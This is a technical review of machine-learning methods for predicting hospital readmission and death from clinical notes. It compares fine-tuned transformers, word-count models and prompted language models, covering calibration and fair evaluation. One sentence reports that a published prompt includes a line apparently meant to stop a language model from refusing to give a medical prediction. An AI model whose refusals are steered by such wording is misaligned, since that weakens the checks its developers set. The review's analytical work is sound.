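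The model learns its weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the hidden tokens in unlabelled text, where 15% are hidden, and whether one passage follows another. The original BERT, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, correctly predicted 57% of the hidden tokens in MIMIC-III notes. After further pretraining on clinical notes, it correctly predicted 87%.

Fine-tuning trains the model on notes from stays with recorded outcomes, adjusting all its weights so that it assigns those outcomes higher probabilities. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of patients who were and were not readmitted, so their model's outputs are too high to be read as risks.

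### How much context adds

*Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* (Roussinov, Conkie and colleagues, 2022) compared several models on about 46,000 stays in MIMIC-III. For 30-day readmission, a logistic regression on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.713, and a transformer pretrained on clinical text reached 0.741.

A much simpler network did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.743. It learns a vector for each word and for each phrase of up to three words, then averages them, ignoring their position in the note. Limiting it to single words lowered its AUROC by 3.2% on average across ten outcomes. A drop of that size would put it at about 0.72 for 30-day readmission, close to the result from word counts. Short phrases such as "missed dialysis" therefore seem to account for most of the gain. The researchers' logistic regression used only single words, so a regression on phrases might have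 come close to the transformer, and a clinician could still look up its weights.

### Notes longer than the model can read

BERT-type models accept at most 512 tokens at a time. The discharge summaries in Roussinov and colleagues' data average about 2,000 tokens, and the psychiatric notes in *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* typically need about 10,000. The limit exists because attention compares every token with every other. A 2,000-token note has 4 million such pairs, and splitting it into four chunks of up to 512 tokens reduces that to about 1 million.

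The easiest solution is to read one part of the note and ignore the rest, but this loses a lot of accuracy. Roussinov and colleagues report these AUROCs for 30-day readmission:

| Text used | Averaged word and phrase vectors | Clinical transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole note | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| First 512 tokens | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| Last 512 tokens | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| 512 tokens from a random place | 0.678 | 0.684 |

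The transformer did slightly better than the simple network on short passages, but reading only part of the note hurt either model's performance more than a better design could help. A buyer should ask whether a product reads the whole note, because software can cut off the end without warning. For the invented patient, that would remove the doctor's record that she declined rehabilitation.

Huang and colleagues instead split the text into chunks, scored each one separately and combined the scores with this rule:

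risk score = (max + mean × *n*/*c*) / (1 + *n*/*c*)

Here max and mean are the highest and average chunk scores, *n* is the number of chunks, and *c* is a constant. The researchers set *c* to 2 because it worked best on their validation data. Suppose a note's four chunks score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The maximum is 0.8, the mean is 0.4 and *n*/*c* is 2, so the result is (0.8 + 0.4 × 2) / (1 + 2), or about 0.53.

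The rule includes the maximum because many chunks contain nothing relevant to readmission, and a plain average would dilute the score of one that does. It includes the mean to limit the effect of a single mistaken high score, and the mean gets more weight as *n* grows. In a note of 20 chunks, the maximum gets one-eleventh of the weight. If one chunk scored 0.8 and the other 19 averaged 0.27, the result would be 0.34.

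The training data was balanced, but about 6.5% of the stays in the full dataset led to a readmission. After correcting for this difference, a score of 0.53 corresponds to a risk of roughly 7%, not 53%.

Splitting the note also keeps the model from connecting facts in different chunks. If the missed dialysis is in the first chunk and the refusal of rehabilitation is in the fourth, the model never processes them together. Training on chunks adds noise too. *ClinicalBERT Deep Learning Predicting Hospital Readmission Using Transformer*, a public adaptation of the code, gives every chunk the label of the whole stay, so a page of routine blood results is labeled as readmission if the patient later returned.

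Roussinov and colleagues tried seven ways of combining chunks. They got the best results by passing the chunks' final vectors, in order, through a second small network. Averaging the vectors lowered the AUROC by about 2%, and keeping only the highest value in each position lowered it by 15%. They combined vectors rather than scores, so their comparison doesn't directly test the ClinicalBERT rule.

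### Longer inputs and summaries

Some transformers accept longer inputs. Clinical Longformer can process up to 4,096 tokens because most tokens attend only to their neighbours. That is enough for an average MIMIC-III summary, but not for a 10,000-token psychiatric note.

The psychiatric study used a language model, Mistral 7B, to shorten each note to roughly 300 tokens, then fine-tuned BiomedBERT, a BERT-type model, to predict readmission from the summaries. It tested three prompts, one for a general summary, one for a list of risk factors chosen by psychiatric experts, and one for a timeline, and also averaged the predictions from all three. The comparison model was a support vector machine trained on word counts from the full notes. The table gives the AUROC at each of the four hospitals.

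| Training notes at the hospital | Full note, word counts | General summary | Risk-factor summary | Three summaries, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,840 | 0.592 | 0.648 | 0.589 | 0.667 |
| 6,066 | 0.577 | 0.605 | 0.519 | 0.601 |
| 979 | 0.542 | 0.540 | 0.517 | 0.594 |
| 793 | 0.575 | 0.480 | 0.491 | 0.535 |

The averaged predictions scored higher than those from word counts at three hospitals but not at the smallest, where the transformer had few notes to learn from. All the scores are low. The risk-factor summaries did surprisingly badly, which suggests that they left out details that mattered more than the factors the experts listed.

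Giving Clinical Longformer a longer input did not help either. Its AUROC was lower at every hospital when the researchers joined the three summaries into one text than when it scored them separately and averaged the results.

### ClinicalBERT's results

The revised *ClinicalBERT* (2019) reports an AUROC of 0.714 for a transformer predicting 30-day readmission from MIMIC-III discharge summaries, compared with 0.684 for a logistic regression on the counts of 5,000 words. Huang and colleagues had first reported 0.768 for the transformer and the same 0.684 for the regression, so the revision reduced the gap from 0.084 to 0.030.

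According to ecosyste.ms' *ClinicalBERT*, which reproduces the project's notes, the researchers updated the results "using the correct pretraining test splitting method". If a model has read the test patients' notes during pretraining, the test doesn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar notes. The researchers also changed the classification layer and training settings, so the corrected split may not explain the whole drop.

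The same concern applies to a similar model described in *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*. Its developers pretrained it on all MIMIC notes, including any that later ended up in test sets, and expected the effect to be negligible. Roussinov and colleagues built their transformer on this model, so their 0.741 may be slightly too high.

ClinicalBERT's test sets were small. The data included 2,963 readmissions, and the adapted code puts a tenth of them in the test set with an equal number of other stays, for a total of about 590. An AUROC from one test set of that size has a margin of error of about ±0.04. The researchers averaged the scores from five test sets, which reduces the error, but those scores varied by nearly as much as the remaining gap. The adapted code also splits the data by stay, so the same patient could appear in both training and test data.

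At a threshold where 80% of flagged patients were readmitted, ClinicalBERT identified 24% of the readmissions and a word-count model identified 22%. Half the test patients were readmitted, so at the true readmission rate about 22% of flagged patients would be readmitted. McInerney and colleagues, also using MIMIC-III, later found that a model with 30,000 word weights outperformed ClinicalBERT. The 2019 ClinicalBERT paper matters more for its method than for its lead over word counts.

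### Asking a large language model for a prediction

In zero-shot use, the hospital gives a language model the note and a question, with no labelled examples. Zhan and colleagues told the model to act as an oncologist, gave it the discharge note, and asked it to classify the patient's 90-day survival outlook as "POSITIVE" or "NEGATIVE". In an example in *MedJev* (2026), the model receives structured data instead of a note and is asked whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

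A prompt can also include example cases with their outcomes, which is called few-shot prompting. One such prompt in *REACT-LLM* (2025) contains the sentence "I know you are not a medical professional" but still requires a prediction, presumably to stop the model from refusing.

A one-word answer can't rank patients, so researchers need some way to get a number. They can ask the model to state a percentage, or they can use the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Before producing a word, the model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. For a yes-or-no question, the risk is:

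P(yes) = exp(logit of "yes") / (exp(logit of "yes") + exp(logit of "no"))

If the logit for "yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "no", the risk is 73%, and if it is 3 higher, the risk is 95%. The method fails if the model starts with a comment instead of an answer, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) warns. It also can't be used with some vendors' models because those vendors don't provide token probabilities. A third option is to ask the same question ten times and count the "yes" answers, but this allows only 11 different scores.

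The stated percentage and the token probability can differ because the model produces them in different ways. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which token probabilities were more accurate than stated ones on health questions, especially for smaller models.

Neither number has to match the readmission rate. A token probability describes how likely a word is to come next in a text, and nothing in zero-shot use adjusts it to the hospital's patient outcomes. In the psychiatric study, the share of patients that Llama-3.1-8B predicted would return was far from the true share and depended heavily on the form of the text. At the smallest hospital, the model labelled many patients "not readmitted" from full notes, but almost none from timelines of the same stays.

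Asking a model to reason before it answers can make its predicted probabilities worse. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two language models predict death in hospital for 3,228 MIMIC-III patients from measurements over time. When the models answered directly, their confidence ranged from 50% to nearly 100%. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first, its confidence never fell below 99.98%, which left almost no variation to rank patients by. In 72% of cases, its reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and its answer followed from that sentence.

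Repeating the question ten times did not fix calibration. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 24 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 58 for the smaller Qwen3-14B. Jang and colleagues improved calibration by training a model to argue for each outcome and then answer without first writing a verdict. That training needs labelled patients, so the model is no longer zero-shot.

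*GLoC-EHR* (2026) also reports that step-by-step reasoning lowered the AUROC of zero-shot models, which already scored well below trained ones. Both studies used structured data, so the effect may differ for notes.

### What a clinician can and can't read

A language model's written reasons come from the same network as its answer and aren't a record of how it reached that answer. They affect the answer only if the model writes them first, and even then they don't show why the model chose them or what else in the note affected the result. For the invented patient, a model might cite the missed dialysis and still be responding mainly to her age. Jang and colleagues found that the reasons usually supported one outcome and left out evidence for the other.

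| Method | What a clinician can read | What nobody can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer with chunks | The score of each chunk and the rule that combines them | How the words in a chunk produced its score |
| Long-input transformer | The note and the final score | Everything in between |
| Summary, then transformer | The summary | Why the language model left facts out, and how the second model scored the rest |
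| Zero-shot, answer only | The prompt and the probability | How the note led to that probability |
| Zero-shot with reasons | The prompt, reasons and answer | Why the model chose those reasons, and what else affected the answer |

Huang and colleagues suggest inspecting the attention weights to see which words matter. But a full chunk of 512 tokens has about 38 million weights (512 × 512 pairs in each of 144 attention calculations), and each measures only how much the model uses one token when processing another, not whether either token raises the predicted risk.

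### Computing, privacy and updates

Fine-tuning a BERT-type model takes fairly little computing time. Roussinov and colleagues' slowest complete model took about 15 minutes on one data-centre graphics card. In the psychiatric study, one workstation with a consumer graphics card summarized the largest hospital's 12,842 notes within a day. Fine-tuning a large language model on long notes takes far more memory and computing power, which is one reason the psychiatric study's researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on summaries instead.

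The main drawback of a small model is the work it requires from the hospital. The revised *ClinicalBERT* recommends training on the hospital's own notes because writing habits differ between hospitals, and NYU Langone built its model from its own records. This requires labelled stays and staff who can maintain the model. Zero-shot use avoids the training, but the hospital still needs labelled stays to check the predicted risks.

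Discharge notes contain highly sensitive information. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the hospital must send a patient's note outside the hospital for every prediction, which requires a contract and safeguards that satisfy privacy law. Running an open model on the hospital's own computers avoids this, though it may be less capable than the vendor's best model.

A vendor can also replace or retire a model while the hospital's prompt stays the same. If the new version gives slightly higher probabilities, a fixed 30% threshold will flag more patients even though their risks haven't changed. The hospital should insist on a fixed version, store the version number with each prediction, and keep a set of past notes with known outcomes. Running a new version on that set before switching will show whether its ranking or calibration has changed.

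## Comparing the models on the same patients

Most of the AUROCs in the previous sections come from different groups of patients, so they don't show how much accuracy a hospital gives up by choosing a transparent model. Five studies have each compared several kinds of model on one group of patients. Their conclusions differ on whether language models are now more accurate than older methods, largely because the studies changed different things between one model and the next.

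### What a fair comparison needs

The models have to predict the same outcome for the same patients, using only what the hospital knew at the same moment. It is easy to get the timing wrong, for example by comparing a model that uses the invented patient's emergency department vital signs, taken when she arrived breathless and overloaded with fluid, with one that uses her discharge note. The note also describes her recovery over the next five days, so part of the second model's advantage would come from having later information.

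A fair comparison also requires tuning each model with similar care. If researchers try dozens of settings for a transformer but run the regression on default settings, the difference in performance partly reflects the extra tuning. Missing inputs also make the comparison unfair, as when the regression leaves out earlier admissions or the transformer is given only the first 512 tokens of a long note.

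Because any test set is a sample, a comparison needs a margin of error for the difference between the two AUROCs. A paired bootstrap provides one:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some patients will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate both models' AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
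3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If some patients have several stays, each draw should take a patient with all of her stays.

Pairing helps because both models tend to find the same patients hard, so their AUROCs rise and fall together from one sample to the next. If the two AUROCs have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ and a correlation *r*, then:

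standard error of the difference = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r* *s*₁*s*₂)

Suppose two models differ by 0.03 and each has a standard error of 0.02. If a reader treats them as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.025 to 0.085, so the gap could be due to chance. With a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for two models scoring the same patients, the interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.055, which shows a real difference, though its size is still uncertain.

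A fair comparison also reports calibration, measured on patients with the true readmission rate.

### Changing the data or changing the model

Many papers compare a regression on structured data with a transformer on notes. That changes two things at once, as a small grid shows:

| | Structured data | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A | B |
| Transformer | C | D |

If each letter stands for an AUROC, the gap that these papers report is D − A, which has two parts:

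D − A = (B − A) + (D − B)

B − A comes from using notes instead of structured data in the regression, and D − B comes from replacing that regression with a transformer that also uses the notes. A hospital that insists on a regression can still use information from the notes, so only D − B measures what it loses by not using a transformer. The total difference can also be split through C, and the result may differ if transformers are better suited to one kind of data.

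Large language models that make predictions from a prompt, without training on labelled patients, need a separate row. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on structured data. *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did too, after turning diagnosis, procedure and drug codes into text. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on both structured data and notes, and an earlier preprint (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed results for most of the models. The other two studies are the comparison of notes and codes by He, Li and colleagues and *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction*.

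The table shows the AUROCs in each cell. All are for readmission except those of Brown and colleagues, who predicted two other outcomes.

| Study | Structured: regression | Structured: other trained models | Structured: prompted | Notes: word counts | Notes: fine-tuned transformer | Notes: prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Li and colleagues | 0.65–0.67 | 0.65–0.67 | – | – | 0.72 | 0.66 |
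| Psychiatric study | – | – | – | 0.54–0.59 | 0.51–0.68 (averaged summaries) | Yes-or-no answers only |
| Brown and colleagues | – | 0.85 and 0.89 | 0.63 and 0.60 | – | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.40–0.50 | – | – | – |
| Zhu and colleagues | – | 0.52–0.83 | 0.50–0.74 | – | 0.68–0.76 | 0.58–0.88 |

None of the five papers tests a regression on structured data, a regression on notes and a transformer on notes all on the same patients, so none provides the results needed to split the gap with the formula. None tests a GAM either, although it is the transparent model most likely to perform about as well as boosted trees.

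### A short list of numbers against the whole note

The comparison by He, Li and colleagues fills cells A and D. Their Clinical Longformer scored 0.72 on MIMIC-IV discharge notes, 0.05 to 0.07 above the four models that used structured data. They tuned those four models properly, trying 80 combinations of settings for each.

The structured inputs, however, were limited mainly to the LACE score, age, sex, vital signs from emergency triage, and blood tests for creatinine, haemoglobin and white cells. The models did not receive individual diagnoses, drugs or the number of earlier admissions, and the triage vital signs describe the patient on arrival, not at discharge. Najafi and colleagues reached 0.741 on MIMIC-IV with boosted trees and a far longer list of codes. They studied different patients, so their result doesn't prove that codes predict outcomes better than notes, but it suggests that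 a gap of 0.05 might not remain with a better structured model.

The same study also tested a general Longformer, which differed only in lacking the further training on clinical text. It reached 0.70 on the same notes, so most of the advantage over the structured models didn't depend on medical pretraining. That advantage might have come from the words alone, but the researchers didn't test a model that used only word counts.

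The logistic regression is the only model in the five studies that a clinician could plausibly read in full. Because its weights are published, a reader can catch a mistake in how the paper describes them. The researchers report that each extra beat per minute of heart rate multiplies the odds of readmission by 1.06, which would mean that a pulse 20 beats faster triples the odds. But they had standardized the inputs, so 1.06 is probably the odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation, or nearly 19 beats per minute. With the same correction, their odds ratio of 1.58 for LACE becomes about 1.27 per point, close to the 1.21 in the original Ontario data.

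The researchers balanced the data before splitting it, cutting the patients who weren't readmitted from 82,659 to 24,459, so the test set was balanced too. Discarding patients at random hardly changes the AUROC, but it makes false alarms look rarer than they are. Clinical Longformer had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.70 on the balanced test set. If the two groups were equal in size, about 23% of the original patients had been readmitted, and at that rate only about 35% of the patients the model flags would be readmitted.

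The Brier scores have the same limitation. Clinical Longformer scored 0.214 and logistic regression 0.231, while predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25 in a balanced sample. The researchers describe Clinical Longformer as well calibrated, which is true for a population in which half the patients return. In the original population, about 23% of the patients it gives a 50% risk would return.

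### Word counts and transformers on psychiatric notes

The psychiatric study has no structured data, but it helps separate the effect of the text from that of the model. As the previous section described, its transformer read short summaries written by a language model, while the comparison model counted words in the full notes. The researchers also trained the word-count model on the summaries, joined into one text. With this third result, we can split the gap between the transformer and the original word-count model at each of the four hospitals.

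| Training notes | Word counts, full note | Word counts, summaries | Transformer, summaries | Gain from summarizing | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,840 | 0.592 | 0.623 | 0.667 | +0.031 | +0.044 |
| 6,066 | 0.577 | 0.585 | 0.601 | +0.008 | +0.015 |
| 979 | 0.542 | 0.552 | 0.594 | +0.010 | +0.042 |
| 793 | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.535 | −0.010 | −0.029 |

At the largest hospital, the transformer using summaries beat the word-count model using full notes by 0.075. About two-fifths of that gap came from summarizing the notes, which also helped the word-count model. This share is approximate because the word-count model processed the three summaries together, while the transformer scored each one separately before the scores were averaged.

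Comparing the models on the general summary alone is a cleaner test. The transformer led by 0.040 and 0.027 at the two hospitals with thousands of training notes, and trailed by 0.020 and 0.061 at the two with fewer than a thousand. This would be expected if a transformer needs many labelled notes. But the smaller hospitals also had small test sets. The smallest had 242 test notes, so its AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, which is too wide to tell which model is better there. The largest had 2,610 test notes, and the margin is about 0.024 for each model.

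The researchers repeated the training with different random starting points and reported how much the results varied. This measures variation from training but not from which patients ended up in the test set, which a paired bootstrap would have measured. The four hospitals also belong to one health system, and the best AUROC in the study, from Clinical Longformer at the largest hospital, is only 0.675. A word-count regression has thousands of weights, so even where it matches the transformer, a clinician can't read the whole model.

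In the three MIMIC-III studies described earlier, the difference in performance between a clinical transformer and a word-count model on the same notes was also small, and in one study the word-count model did better.

### Prompted language models on structured data

Brown and colleagues compared boosted trees with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at two hospitals. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, the models predicted whether a patient would go home within 24 hours. In the Boston data, they predicted whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The language models received each patient's data as a list of named values and had to give a prediction and a probability.

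| Model | AUROC, discharge | Brier score, discharge | AUROC, intensive care | Brier score, intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five similar cases | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |

The Vanderbilt test favoured the boosted trees. Its inputs included 15 features from the audit log, a record of what staff do in the computer system, and the researchers chose those features by how much they helped boosted trees. GPT-4 had no way to learn what a high count of some action means at Vanderbilt. But the trees beat GPT-4 by even more in the Boston test, which used ordinary inputs such as age, triage vital signs and numbers of earlier visits. The trees ran on default settings, so tuning doesn't explain their lead.

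Researchers should report more than one measure of a model's performance. For intensive care, GPT-3.5 had a far better Brier score than GPT-4 (0.060 versus 0.219) but ranked patients barely better than chance. Few emergency patients move to intensive care, so a model can get a good Brier score by giving nearly everyone a low risk, even if it doesn't help a doctor identify which patients will move there.

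Chen and colleagues tested readmission prediction using each adult's first hospital stay in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They balanced the training data but not the test data. The table gives AUROCs for readmission in MIMIC-III.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.717 |
| Random forest | 0.693 |
| Boosted trees | 0.692 |
| Logistic regression | 0.692 |
| Small transformer trained on the codes | 0.673 |
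| 15 prompted language models | 0.395–0.498 |

Logistic regression tied with boosted trees and beat a transformer trained on the same codes. Balancing the training data may have helped the regression. Only about 7% of these patients were readmitted, so keeping an equal number who weren't discards roughly 85% of the data, and scarce data hurts complex models more than simple ones. The regression still isn't transparent, because its inputs include large vocabularies of diagnoses, procedures and drugs.

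The prompted models did worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.395 means that reversing the model's ranking would give 0.605. One possible cause is death in hospital. The researchers kept adults' first stays with complete records, and about 12% of patients in the same database died during the stay being studied. If those patients stayed in the readmission data, they count as "not readmitted". A language model that rates the sickest patients as most likely to return would wrongly rank them near the top, while a trained model would learn that they never come back. Both effects would widen the gap between the prompted and trained models without showing how well either predicts readmission for patients who went home.

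Larger language models, more elaborate prompts and fine-tuning didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning improved predictions of length of stay and death, but not of readmission. All the language models were open, had at most about 70 billion parameters, and were released in 2024 or earlier. The researchers excluded closed models because they understood the MIMIC data agreement to forbid using them.

Zhu and colleagues tested stronger models on structured data and still found that the best of the trained models performed better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.739 for readmission, compared with 0.825 for an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in chronological order. The researchers emphasize that prompted models often beat conventional ones, but the conventional models in that comparison had learned from only ten patients, while the full training set had 8,750. A hospital with thousands of past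 stays would have no reason to limit its training data to ten patients.

The choice of comparison model also matters. With all the training data, boosted trees reached only 0.618 and 0.642, while the LSTM reached 0.825 on the same patients. Other studies find boosted trees much closer to neural networks, so the trees may have received a poorer version of the daily measurements. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the trees but lower than the LSTM, so comparing it with only one of them would have led to a firm conclusion for or against it, depending on which was used.

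### The 0.876 for readmission

The results on notes look very different. In Zhu and colleagues' test on MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, reached an AUROC of 0.876 for 30-day readmission with no training on labelled patients. GPT-5 reached 0.863, and the best fine-tuned BERT-type model, GatorTron, reached 0.760. No other study in this field that avoids obvious leakage reports an AUROC close to 0.876, so the test needs careful checking.

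Patients who died within 30 days of discharge also count as readmitted, and the prompt asked for the probability of "unplanned hospital readmission OR death". Death is easy to predict when the note describes a patient going home to a hospice. The paper also defines readmission inconsistently. The caption to its patient counts describes readmission to intensive care, while the methods describe any later admission.

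The test set had 200 notes, of which 53 were positive. It also contained 17 patients who had died in hospital, before any discharge. The definition covers deaths after discharge and leaves the label of these 17 unclear. They matter because a model can recognize them easily. An AUROC is an average over the positive patients, so if all 17 count as positive, it splits like this:

AUROC = (17/53) × (AUROC for the 17 deaths) + (36/53) × (AUROC for the other 36)

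If o3-mini-high ranked every one of the 17 above all the negative patients, its AUROC for the other 36 was about 0.82.

The same assumption would explain a strange result in the preprint. DeepSeek-R1 had the best AUROC for recognizing deaths in hospital from notes, 0.976, but only 0.582 for readmission. If it gave the 17 dead patients a readmission risk of zero because they couldn't return, its AUROC for the other 36 would be about 0.86, as good as that of o3-mini-high. Its AUPRC of 0.56 also fits this explanation. That is twice what chance would give, which is odd for a model with an AUROC so near 0.5 unless it ranked many positive patients very high and others at the very bottom. This explanation is a guess, but 17 patients could move an AUROC by 0.3 in this way.

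Even 0.82 wouldn't be a figure for readmission, because the other 36 include patients who died after discharge. The task in Zhu and colleagues' preprint also seems to have been easier in other ways. The preprint and the study by He, Li and colleagues both prompted a version of Qwen2.5-7B with MIMIC-IV discharge notes, but the model reached 0.773 in the preprint and 0.66 in the other study. The prompts and the methods of getting a probability differed, but a gap of 0.11 for nearly the same model is better evidence about the patients and labels than about language models.

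The fine-tuned models were also at a disadvantage because they read at most 512 tokens of each note, while the prompted models read up to 8,192. The 512-token limit applied even to Clinical Longformer, which can take far more. In Roussinov and colleagues' data, cutting notes to their first 512 tokens lowered a clinical transformer's AUROC by 0.044. Adding 0.044 to GatorTron's AUROC of 0.760 gives about 0.80, which would close more than a third of its gap to o3-mini-high.

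The gap of 0.116 between the models may also be partly due to chance. The researchers resampled the test set 100 times for each model but give no interval for the difference. Their standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.22 if the two models are treated as independent, and a paired bootstrap would probably narrow it. The prompted model most likely did rank these patients better, but how much better is uncertain.

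General ability also did not predict the ranking well. Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, reached 0.852, while the much larger GPT-4o reached 0.759. How the models handled the 17 deaths could explain this difference too. The newest models in the study are GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers ran in September 2025. The results give little basis for predicting how later models would do.

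A high AUROC also doesn't mean that the predicted risks are usable. Five clinicians reviewed 100 predictions of death and readmission that the best language models had made from notes and structured data. The models had flagged 75 of these cases, and 15 of those flags were correct. A team that acted on every flag would have spent four-fifths of its effort on patients who didn't have the outcome. The study's accuracy measures for these tasks, AUROC and AUPRC, wouldn't show this problem.

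### Notes and structured data together

It would be natural to expect the best results from a model that uses both sources. For GPT-5, adding structured data to the notes made things worse. Zhu and colleagues report these AUROCs for readmission:

| Input to GPT-5 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Structured data | 0.657 |
| Notes | 0.863 |
| Both | 0.738 |

Only the data change in this comparison, so the difference of 0.206 between structured data and notes is due to the data, at least for this model and this mixed outcome. The researchers suggest that long lists of measurements led the model to give too little weight to the stronger evidence in the note. The order and format of the data also changed the results.

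Combining the two sources didn't help the trained models either. The best combined model scored 0.822, while the LSTM scored 0.825 on structured data alone. The combined model processed the notes with a language model fine-tuned on 512-token inputs, so longer inputs might have helped more. Adding notes to codes did slightly improve Almeida and colleagues' model.

### Predicting death from finished notes and from early ones

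DeepSeek-V3.1 achieved the highest AUROC that Zhu and colleagues report for notes, 0.979, when identifying deaths in hospital from discharge summaries. They removed words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary of a fatal stay still describes the patient's last days. They acknowledge this and call the task document classification. It could help a hospital sort old records, but the result does not show how well the model would predict deaths in advance.

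Another, fairer test used only notes from the first 24 hours of each stay in MIMIC-III, so every model had to predict deaths before they happened.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.908 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.898 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning, prompted | 0.884 |
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 0.880 |

The gap between the best prompted model and the fine-tuned one shrinks to 0.028. Only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so each AUROC has a margin of error of nearly 0.1 either way, and the order of these four models could easily change with other patients. Having MIMIC-III notes in its pretraining data gave GatorTron some advantage, but it was again limited to reading 512 tokens. The result supports the modest claim that a prompted model can roughly match a fine-tuned one without any labelled patients, which is useful to a hospital with few records of its own. But the result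 concerns death during the stay, which is easier to predict than readmission, and the study has no regression on word counts or on structured data from the same 24 hours, so it doesn't show what a simpler model would have scored.

### What each gap supports

A positive number in this table means that the second model or input named in the row had the higher AUROC.

| What changed | Gap in AUROC | What it supports |
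|---|---|---|
| Short structured list to transformer on notes (He, Li and colleagues) | +0.05 to +0.07 | Notes contain information that LACE, triage vital signs and three blood tests miss. The gap mixes data and model. |
| Word counts to transformer, same MIMIC-III notes (Roussinov, Huang, McInerney and their colleagues) | −0.03 to +0.03 | On the same text, a fine-tuned transformer gains little and sometimes loses. |
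| Word counts to transformer, same psychiatric summaries (psychiatric study) | −0.03 to +0.04 | A transformer is more likely to help a hospital with thousands of labelled notes. |
| Logistic regression to boosted trees, same structured data (Chen and colleagues; Iwagami and colleagues; Najafi and colleagues) | 0.00 to +0.04 | Boosted trees rank patients slightly better at most, though several of these regressions are too large to read. |
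| GAM with pairs to boosted trees, same inputs (Caruana and colleagues) | +0.001 | An additive model can match boosted trees for readmission, but this one had 4,456 terms. |
| Trained model to prompted language model, structured data (Brown and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | −0.19 to −0.30 | A hospital with labelled records should train a model on them. The language models date from 2024 or earlier. |
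| Fine-tuned transformer to prompted language model, discharge notes (He, Li and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues) | −0.06 and +0.12 | The studies disagree, and the larger gap includes deaths and unequal lengths of text. |
| Fine-tuned transformer to prompted language model, first-day notes (Zhu and colleagues) | +0.03 | The two are about level for death in hospital, with only 20 deaths to judge by. |

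## Testing the model at another hospital

The comparisons in the previous section mostly tested models on patients from the same hospital or health system that supplied the training data. A hospital that buys a model needs to know how well it works at hospitals that didn't supply that data. In intensive care, simple models have lost less accuracy than complex ones when researchers tested them at other hospitals. But regressions, boosted trees and transformers have all given badly wrong risk estimates at some hospitals, and few researchers have tested note-based models at another hospital.

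### Later patients, sister hospitals and unrelated hospitals

The easiest test uses later patients at the hospital that built the model. Treatments and coding rules may have changed, but the laboratory, the computer system and many of the doctors are the same. Accuracy can still drop noticeably. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* reports that NYUTron, NYU Langone's language model, had an AUROC of 0.841 on randomly chosen discharge notes and 0.802 on notes from the months after the training period.

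A sister hospital treats different patients but belongs to the same health system, so it may share record software, note templates and staff. An unrelated hospital may share none of these, so testing there most closely matches what happens when a hospital buys a model from outside.

Papers sometimes describe a test on later patients as external validation. In *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission*, Lee, Asghar and colleagues (2026) trained models on US discharges of patients with head and neck cancer from 2016 to 2019, and tested them on 2020 discharges from the same national database. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) more accurately call a similar test at one Taiwanese hospital a temporal validation.

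Researchers may also train a new model at the second hospital using the same method, rather than test the first hospital's model there. *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024) did this by fine-tuning its language models afresh on a second dataset. This suggests that the method works in more than one place, but it doesn't show whether the first hospital's model would have worked at the second, which matters to buyers because they usually get a finished model.

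### How to run the test

1. Freeze the model. This includes its weights, its rules for filling in missing values, its threshold for flagging a patient and, for a language model, the prompt and version.
2. Map the data. The new hospital may use different units, codes or tests. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025), in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, found that two Dutch hospitals measured the same heart enzyme differently, one by mass and the other by activity. They could use only the fact that someone had ordered the test.
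3. Apply the same outcome definition, including the time window and the treatment of deaths, planned returns and returns to other hospitals.
4. Calculate the AUROC with a 95% interval. With 100 readmissions among 600 discharges, an AUROC near 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.06 either way, so a test of that size could miss a modest drop.
5. Measure calibration, both overall and in the main groups of patients.
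6. Decide whether to recalibrate, retrain or reject the model.

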